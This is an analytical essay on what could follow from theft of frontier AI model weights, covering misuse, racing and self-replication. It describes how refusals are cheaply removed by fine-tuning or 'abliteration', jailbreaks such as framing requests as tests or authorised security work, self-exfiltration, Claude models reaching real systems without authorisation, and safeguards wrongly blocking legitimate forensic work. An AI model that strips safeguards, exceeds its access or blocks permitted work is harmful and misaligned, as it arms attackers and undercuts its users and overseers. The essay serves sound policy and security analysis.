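# What could follow from the theft of advanced AI model weights: misuse, a faster race and self-replication

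## What stolen weights give a thief

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Before training, the numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. The developer then has the model predict the next word or word fragment across enormous quantities of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The trained weights together determine what the model can do, such as answer questions in Farsi or find flaws in software. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other computers, and the developer may never find out.

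Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights by people, whether outsiders or insiders. The worry is mostly about frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable of their time. People who write about it tend to name some mix of three harms: deliberate misuse of the stolen model, a faster and less careful race between states or companies, and AI systems that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. How bad any of these could get depends on what the thief has immediately after the theft, which is a lot, though less than the developer has.

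### Why a copy is cheap

Model weights are far more expensive to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, singled out the weights in its study of how developers could protect frontier models because they hold the results of every costly step of training in one object. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or roughly 12 trillion words. Copying the weights takes only storage and bandwidth for a few terabytes, plus whatever the break-in costs.

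Even the training figures leave out much of the spending a thief avoids, including the cost of failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of one of its models. That sum excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

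Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that far more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than can afford to build one.

### Which safeguards disappear

A developer that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send text and get text back, and most of the safeguards apply to that exchange. The developer can check who holds an account, run filters (usually called classifiers) that block dangerous requests and answers, and keep logs to search for patterns of abuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response among its protections against chemical and biological weapons in one of its risk reports.

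The filters a developer uses to block misuse are not part of the weights file. Anthropic sells two models with identical weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report by the security blog rud.is. Fable 5 has broader filters and is on general release, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited partners. A thief who copied the weights of either model would have both. Filters can also fail without stopping the model from working. Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, and the contractors kept using the models throughout, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

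Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could test their hacking ability, and a configuration mistake let them reach the internet. The tests prompted the models to hack, and a thief could prompt a stolen model in the same way.

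Nobody can withdraw access to a stolen copy on someone else's machines, either. Developers can do so for models they host, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes a case. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every user within hours, and the department lifted the last restrictions only on 30 June. In a smaller incident in April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that response would have achieved very little if the contractors had taken the weights.

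The developer's ability to monitor how its model is used is probably the least noticed loss. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign or a weapons project can consist of requests that look harmless individually. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company described cases of abuse it had found on its own services and tried to measure the uplift in each, meaning how much more harm people did with the model than they would have done without it. Misuse of a stolen copy leaves the developer with no such record and no way to ban the user, and governments lose a source of warning.

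A stolen model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse certain requests, because that training is part of the weights. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 study, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief can remove the refusals with fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training.

### What the thief still lacks

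To use stolen weights, a thief needs computers to run them on, and the number needed varies enormously from one harm to another. The thief also needs some skill in machine learning and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights because an engineer could memorize it, and thought an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights file. Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights from scratch. That seems right for a state or a large company, but the computers may be a real obstacle for a handful of people with no data centre.

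Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stealing weights with stealing the training code, the training data and the know-how behind them. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", and its holder can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research. Stolen know-how gives a thief nothing to run, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every later generation of models. Weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but on their own they don't give a thief the ability to make the next model.

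Developers connect their models to search engines, programming tools and programs that break long tasks into steps. Anderljung and colleagues point out that these additions can make a system more capable even when the model itself stays almost the same. A thief who has only the weights must rebuild this software or make do with public versions.

A thief doesn't get the developer's later versions, so a stolen model becomes outdated. It also becomes easier to match as others grow more efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace held, a rival could match a stolen model two years after the theft with an eighth of the computing needed at the time of the theft. When Rodriguez asked Nevo about this ageing, he said its importance depends on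 the harm. He agreed that obsolescence matters in a contest between countries over who has the best models, although a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But if somebody wants to do something terrible and the stolen model is capable of it, he said, it makes no difference that the developer has a better model a few months later.

### Theft, self-exfiltration, distillation and open release

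Several other events put a model's abilities outside its developer's control, and commentators often call them all theft.

In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights out. This can happen without a human thief, so there may be nobody in control of the copy afterwards. Theft by humans can lead to a similar result less directly, if the thieves run the model without monitoring and lose control of it.

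Distillation copies some of a model's abilities into a different model without taking the original's weights. A company sends a large number of questions to somebody else's model and trains its own model on the answers. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, this often costs much less than developing the original, and developers' terms of use forbid it when the aim is to replicate a leading model without permission. Anthropic, according to rud.is, counts a distillation attack as successful when the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves measurably at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American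 models. That finding is about distillation and is little evidence of how often anyone steals weights. The two are easy to confuse because the bill that The Straits Times describes is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, though it targets copying by query, and RAND includes distillation in its list of ways to attack weights.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Smalley (2026) explains in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Open release has the same technical effect on safeguards as theft and spreads the weights much more widely, but the developer can test the model first and decide against publishing. RAND's view was that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no further value.

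### How hard a theft is today

RAND's 2024 study also supplied the security scale that officials and journalists now use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways to attack a weight file, and sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by their people, time and money. A developer at a given security level (SL1 to SL5) should be able to withstand attackers in the category with the same number.

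| Attacker category | Rough size of the operation | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
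| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: might plausibly stop most top-priority state operations |

The budget ceiling for a standard state operation is about an eighth of the training cost RAND gave for GPT-4. The ceiling for a top-priority operation is far above that cost, but a state might rationally spend that much because the theft also saves staff, data and years of research. The wording for SL5 is noticeably weaker than for the other levels.

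On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the FT cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the story. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow work on improving models.

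For Anthropic, the claim has support beyond unnamed sources. The company wrote in its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by rud.is, that its protections address criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states with novel attack methods. It added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of defending against those threats. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the exclusion is consistent with Rosen's "not even fully". The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, consisting of the newspaper's sources, Rosen's judgement and Anthropic's remark about the industry as a whole.

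Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, partly because its network is growing and the new data centres have uneven security. The other reason is that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to get dangerous help through ordinary access to the models, which makes the weights more attractive to steal.

The US National Security Agency warned in the same week as the Financial Times report that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies threaten widely used encryption. Rivals who stole those discoveries or made them through their own research could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. The agency and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

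### Where the list of harms comes from

In 2022, Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that states would hack AI developers to get ahead in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They thought good security would lower the risk of human extinction by easing the competitive pressure on developers and making it harder for incautious groups to build such systems at all. Both arguments apply even if the thief doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

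A year later, Anderljung and colleagues described a "proliferation problem". Dangerous abilities could spread through theft, open release or independent reproduction to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach. Their main concern was misuse. They also listed evading human control as a dangerous capability a model might have, but did not present it as a result of theft. In 2024, RAND also focused on abuse and on the "nearly unrestrained" freedom of whoever holds the weights.

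*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), an essay by a political commentator, comes closest to a full list. Arnold mentions malicious actors, loss of control over AI systems, and the prospect of China reaching advanced general intelligence first, perhaps through espionage. But he ties only the Chinese lead directly to theft, and presents the other two as dangers of AI in general.

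In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about attempts on their weights. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI. Khanna's concern about losing that lead is narrower than Ladish and Heim's, which was that everybody would stop being careful.

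None of these documents lists misuse, a faster race and self-replication together as consequences of weight theft. The three come from people with rather different worries.

### Three harms and four views

Misuse is the deliberate use of the stolen model to cause damage, for instance through cyberattacks or by designing a biological weapon. How much harm this adds depends on how much more people can do with the model than with the other tools they have.

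Theft causes a faster race when it narrows the gap between competitors and leads both the thief and the victim to develop AI sooner and with less caution. The damage comes from what they build or do in a hurry, even if the stolen model itself never harms anyone directly.

Self-replication means that a stolen model, or a system built from it, obtains computers, runs copies of itself on them and keeps the copies running without human help. The harm is that people lose the ability to shut it down, whatever the thief intended.

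People who consider misuse the gravest of the three risks can argue that it takes only one copy and one determined group, and that an ageing model is still good enough. Those who put the race first focus on who is able to steal the weights. If current defences stop criminals but not states, the most likely thief is a government with large computing resources and a reason to use the model for AI research. How much the model would help depends on the research multiplier, the factor by which using it speeds up that research. The argument for ranking self-replication first is that it may be irreversible. Police can arrest a criminal group, and governments can negotiate with each other, but a self-sustaining population of AI systems might leave nobody to arrest or negotiate with. Self-replication is also the most technically demanding of the three, since the model must be able to survive on its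 own and must either try to do so or follow someone who tells it to.

The remaining view is that theft adds little marginal harm, meaning harm beyond what would have happened without it. The marginal harm is smaller if distillation already moves much of the ability across borders and open-weight models catch up with closed ones soon enough. The commentator at rud.is puts this view bluntly, saying that models as capable as the restricted Mythos 5, such as the Chinese GLM 5.3, already "roam free". He labels this as opinion and offers no measurements to support it. If he is right, most of what a thief could do with Mythos 5 is already possible without stealing anything.

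## The view that misuse is the gravest harm

People who worry most about misuse don't accept that equally capable models already "roam free". They think the best closed models can do things that no downloadable model can, and that safeguards are most of what keeps those abilities from people who would kill or steal with them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A frontier model has abilities that would help someone cause very serious harm.
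2. The developer's safeguards withhold those abilities from most people who would abuse them.
3. Whoever steals the weights gets the abilities without the safeguards.
4. Far more people could use such a model than could build one, and a few of them want to cause mass harm.

People who rank misuse above a faster race or self-replication must also assume that a single attack could do enormous damage. Biological weapons are the usual example, because an infectious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Hacking is a more likely use for a stolen model, but the damage is usually easier to repair.

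The first step has decent support, at least for knowledge. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) gave expert virologists and AI models difficult questions about laboratory problems. The experts averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test.

The second step is true, but safeguards are imperfect even before a theft. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. The staff turned to open-weight models, which were evidently good enough for that job. Safeguards have also let harmful requests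 through. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated "with little resistance" with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A thief gains less from removing a safeguard that blocked little to begin with.

Theft also undermines a developer's reasons for judging a model safe enough to sell. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that open-weight models need a wider margin of safety than closed ones. A developer can sell access to a more dangerous model if it is closed, because filters and access checks reduce some of the risk. If somebody steals the weights, the model becomes something close to an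 open-weight model that nobody would have approved for open release.

### Why refusals come off cheaply

The only safeguard that comes with stolen weights is the model's training to refuse certain requests, and removing it takes little work. A model learns most of what it knows in the long first stage of training. The developer adds refusals later, in a much shorter stage that rewards the model for declining certain requests. This mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can run another short stage that rewards compliance instead, and the model has very little to relearn.

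Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* how easily a model's refusals can be removed. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, they found a single pattern of internal activity that distinguished the requests the model refused from the ones it answered. When they erased the pattern, the models largely stopped refusing, and their scores on most general tests barely changed. Hobbyists call this kind of editing "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Many must be variants of the same few originals, but Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells AI security, told the broadcaster that every open-weight model has such a version.

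Retraining works too, and several groups have measured what it costs:

- Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat, in its 70-billion-weight version, for less than $200 on one graphics processor. It then refused about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.
- Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, needed only one training prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. It weakened the refusals of 15 models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from complying with 13% of a broad set of harmful requests to complying with 93%, although the prompt mentioned nothing violent or illegal.
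- Yong and colleagues (2026), in *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, worked on a far larger model, with about a trillion weights. One specialist cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing.

The Kimi result is the most relevant because a stolen frontier model would also be very large. But all three groups measured how often a model complied, and a compliant answer can still be wrong.

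The same caution applies to a more dramatic demonstration by Mindgard, which spent a week getting past the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. Without retraining the model, Mindgard interfered with its instructions and got it to respond as if it were in a test environment. CBS News reports that the model then produced plans for assassinations and bioweapons. Mindgard has an interest in alarming results, and the account doesn't mention anyone checking whether the plans would work.

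Tse and colleagues point to evidence that customising a model with harmless, commonly used training data sometimes weakens its refusals by accident. They also note that serving and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of frontier models. A thief who could run a stolen frontier model could therefore remove its refusals at trivial expense.

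Retraining can't cheaply add much ability to a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking before its release. Even then, it did worse than o3, the company's closed model. This supports the misuse argument in one way, because the strong underlying model is what is worth stealing.

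It also suggests that a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material relevant to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. Retraining the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not restore the knowledge. But the models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt, and they were tiny by frontier standards. If filtering worked as well on a frontier model, the first step of the argument would fail for biology, whoever took the weights.

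### What the laboratory trial found

The best test of whether AI helps beginners do hazardous biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

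The main measure was how many people completed the whole workflow. Four people (5.2%) did so in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

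Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. If a gain of 1.4 times applied separately to each of three successive steps, it would compound to about 2.7 times, which the main measure does not capture. People in the AI group seemed to get further through the intermediate steps before failing.

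Novices do much better with AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and sometimes beat experts. Almost 90% of the novices with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

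### Whether skill and materials stop an attacker

The gap between those two results is the main reason to doubt the misuse argument. Besides having the information, a biological attacker has to obtain the materials, keep cultures alive and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, all without getting caught. Much of the skill comes from practice and is hard to convey in a written answer.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example. Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological weapons all failed. It did make the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, far fewer than it had hoped.

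One can also read Aum's story the other way, because the cult had much of what the objection says attackers lack and failed partly through errors of judgement and technique that a good adviser might have caught. It is unclear whether current models are good enough to catch such errors. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old and well behind the best. It also tested only novices, so it provides no evidence about how much a group with a couple of trained biologists would gain.

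Anthropic's own assessments are about newer models and include more capable users. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | Who the model would significantly help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 | Threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert support | Make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

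Anthropic has applied extra protections against the first kind of help since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 provided it. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

A thief would have the version without safeguards, so this is the most direct official statement of what a stolen frontier model might add in biology. But it is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and nobody has tested it by having a skilled team attempt the laboratory work with and without the model. The company has commercial reasons to understate the danger and, because it markets itself on safety, some reason to overstate it.

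The system card and the trial are compatible, since a model may help experts a good deal but novices little. The effect on experts seems more important for theft, because a group that can steal and run a frontier model is already well resourced, and the trial's 153 beginners don't represent such a group well. Results for beginners become relevant if copies spread beyond the original thief.

One difficulty for the misuse view is that the most likely thieves are governments, which have good reason not to start a pandemic that would reach their own populations. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might want mass death, but it would probably have to get the model from someone else. The catastrophic version of the argument therefore depends on the model reaching such a group after the theft, unless a government wants it for a weapons programme it intends to keep in reserve.

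There is some evidence that people try to misuse AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had been used "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The case is good evidence that somebody made worrying requests and that the existing filters did not stop all of them. But "could support" is a weak claim, because much legitimate biology could also support a weapons programme. The disclosure also doesn't show how close anyone came to a weapon, or how many users Anthropic missed. The case is relevant to theft mostly because Anthropic had logs to search and accounts to close, which it would not have if someone ran stolen weights on their own hardware.

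### Hacking needs no laboratory

The objection about practical skill is much weaker for cyberattacks, because the attacker works with computers and software, and an AI system can carry out many of the steps itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the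 model.

Models began finishing the whole attack that spring. The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. Developers have released stronger models since.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one, because it had no defenders responding and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute's results are therefore better evidence about attacks on small, poorly defended organisations than about attacks on banks or power grids. A 30% success rate is still quite useful to a thief, who loses little when an attempt fails and can use the same model against hundreds of targets.

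People have already used closed models for attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told the model it was doing authorised security tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions per campaign. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model's errors hindered the hackers, as it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

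Criminals with less backing have managed something similar. The Decoder describes three cases from an earlier Anthropic report. One criminal let Claude choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. North Koreans used Claude to get remote jobs at American technology firms under false pretences. A person with little technical skill built ransomware with Claude's help and sold it. This last case is perhaps the clearest real example of a beginner doing harm they could not otherwise have done, and no comparable case in biology is publicly known.

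All of these people used Claude through Anthropic's own service, so they didn't need to steal anything. But Anthropic noticed GTG-1002, spent about ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims. With a stolen copy, the hackers could have dropped the pretence about security tests and kept going for as long as they had computers to run it on. The theft would have changed how long the campaign lasted and how many organisations it reached, more than whether it happened.

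### The encryption discoveries

There has been a quite different example of possible misuse since 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while separately testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies had reported them to the US government and said they were no immediate threat to the public.

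Gupta, relaying the Financial Times, put it more strongly, writing that the two companies had developed software "capable of breaking some encryption standards". The official wording doesn't go that far, because a weakness can be anything from a practical way to read messages to a shortcut that is still too slow to use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices said on 2 December that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". None of them named the systems. According to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), the Financial Times reported that RSA, one of the most widely used methods, is unaffected.

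There are still signs that the matter is serious. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after a briefing: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." The NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of the US government's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods should withstand quantum computers and, according to the companies, don't share the newly found flaws.

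Anthropic and OpenAI say these findings are unrelated to a result Anthropic had published two days before the agencies' warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) explains that the earlier result was a theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum methods, and that independent cryptographers consider the attack impractical.

A thief who took one of the unreleased models might be able to use it to rediscover the weaknesses and look for more. A thief might instead steal the researchers' notes, which would be quicker and need no data centre. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* says that any code-breaking methods the companies discover may be vulnerable to theft.

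Speed matters more here than in most cyber misuse because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to the NSA. New encryption can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. A theft would also remain useful for a fairly long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. A presidential order of June 2026 gives federal bodies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin.

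However, two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that others will too. The companies also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The US agencies expect such abilities to be widely used, including by criminals and adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). If so, a theft would make the harm come sooner, and the damage would depend on how much of the migration was still unfinished at the time of the theft.

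### When the misuser is a government

Spy agencies hold most of the intercepted messages, so they would gain most from a stolen code-breaking method. Governments are therefore the most likely misusers in this case, as well as the most likely thieves. Unlike a criminal, a government can run thousands of copies of the model for years, may regard its actions as lawful, and can use the model against its own citizens, who have no one to turn to for help.

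Agencies with lawful access already want changes to what models refuse. The 2025 Hindustan Times article *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic adjusted so that it would not reject documents with classified markings. Agencies typically need the developer's cooperation to get such a version. A hostile government that stole the weights could make its own adjustments and use the model without any terms of use, including limits on surveillance.

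Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most worrying reason to care about misuse in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that check. For example, a government that once needed thousands of loyal employees to read everyone's messages might need only a data centre. The harm would be less sudden than a pandemic and could last for decades.

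There is some evidence, though not much, that governments would use chatbots this way. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some of the users had asked for help with proposals for monitoring social media, and one wanted a plan for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority. These users were asking for documents, which is far short of using the model to carry out the surveillance.

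Stolen weights probably wouldn't add much to repression in a country with good models of its own. Sorting messages and matching faces don't require the world's best AI, and a government can adapt an open-weight model to do both. Theft is more likely to matter in espionage and cyberattacks, where targets defend themselves and a somewhat stronger model may get in where a weaker one fails.

Even a government that has a model may be slow to put it to use. American intelligence agencies had the leading developers' willing help in 2025, but Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, said in the Hindustan Times article that adoption "probably isn't where we want it to be yet". Many agencies insisted on building their own software around the models and ended up far behind the public versions. A government using stolen weights without the developer's engineers could well be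 slower still.

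## The view that a faster race is the gravest harm

People who think a faster race would be worse than misuse worry mainly about theft by a rival state or company that wants better AI and may have no plan to hurt anyone with the stolen model. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, and a rival could do the same with a stolen one. Even an intelligence service that takes years to adopt a stolen model could pass it to an AI laboratory whose staff would know how to use it.

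People who hold this view fear that a state racing to build AI far beyond human ability might lose control of it, or might keep control and use it to dominate everybody else. Either outcome would affect the whole world, and either could happen without a terrorist being involved. The argument also fits who is likely to steal the weights, since states have a lot to gain from catching up.

### How a theft could speed up a race

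A thief gets the model's abilities immediately. If a state's own best model is a year behind, stealing a frontier model closes that gap in hacking, weapons research, intelligence analysis and anything else the model does well. This advantage fades as the stolen model ages.

The thief can also use the model for AI research, having it write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train models. Whatever the thief discovers this way remains useful after the stolen model is out of date.

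A developer whose model weights are stolen may become less careful. If it believes it is a year ahead, it can spend some of that year testing the model, studying how it misbehaves or waiting for better safeguards. Once a rival has the same model, the developer can no longer count on that time.

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also expects the thief to be careless. He points out that most plans for handling very capable AI depend on whoever runs it being cautious. For instance, OpenAI planned at the time to have human-level AI systems do safety research, but the same systems could also do research on making AI more powerful. Someone who steals a model under pressure seems unlikely to adopt all of the developer's precautions. This is plausible, although a government that wants to stay in power has its own reasons to keep a powerful AI system under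 control.

A victim that neither knows about nor suspects the theft will carry on with the same level of caution but have less time than it thinks. If it does find out, it may slow down for a while, because strict security means waiting for approval to run experiments and letting fewer people use the newest model. Safety researchers could suffer most from this, since much of their work is testing the strongest model available, so a theft could reduce safety work without anyone deciding to cut it.

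A developer that cut safety work wouldn't free up much computing. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The company considers the figure conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. A developer in a hurry would probably gain more by shortening its tests and using new models sooner, so the main concern is that safety work would lose time.

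### Why unreleased models are worth the most

A rival can already rent a released model, directly or through someone else. But in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers an unreleased model the most valuable target if it greatly speeds up AI research. He imagines OpenAI using a future model internally that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier to overtake the leader. Without a large speedup, he thinks the model may not be worth stealing.

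A thief can learn little from the weights alone about how to build the next model, but Banerjee mentions a possible exception. If the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might get the company's secrets by asking the model for them. A reader of his post doubted that current models contain such material. But Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too. A rival might therefore get both a research tool and some of the knowledge needed to use it well.

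Developers would probably tighten security after discovering a theft, so an attacker may get only one good chance, although Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many. An attacker who expected only one would do best to wait for a model that greatly speeds up research. It is therefore risky to infer from a period without thefts that nobody can steal the weights.

### What happens to a six-month lead

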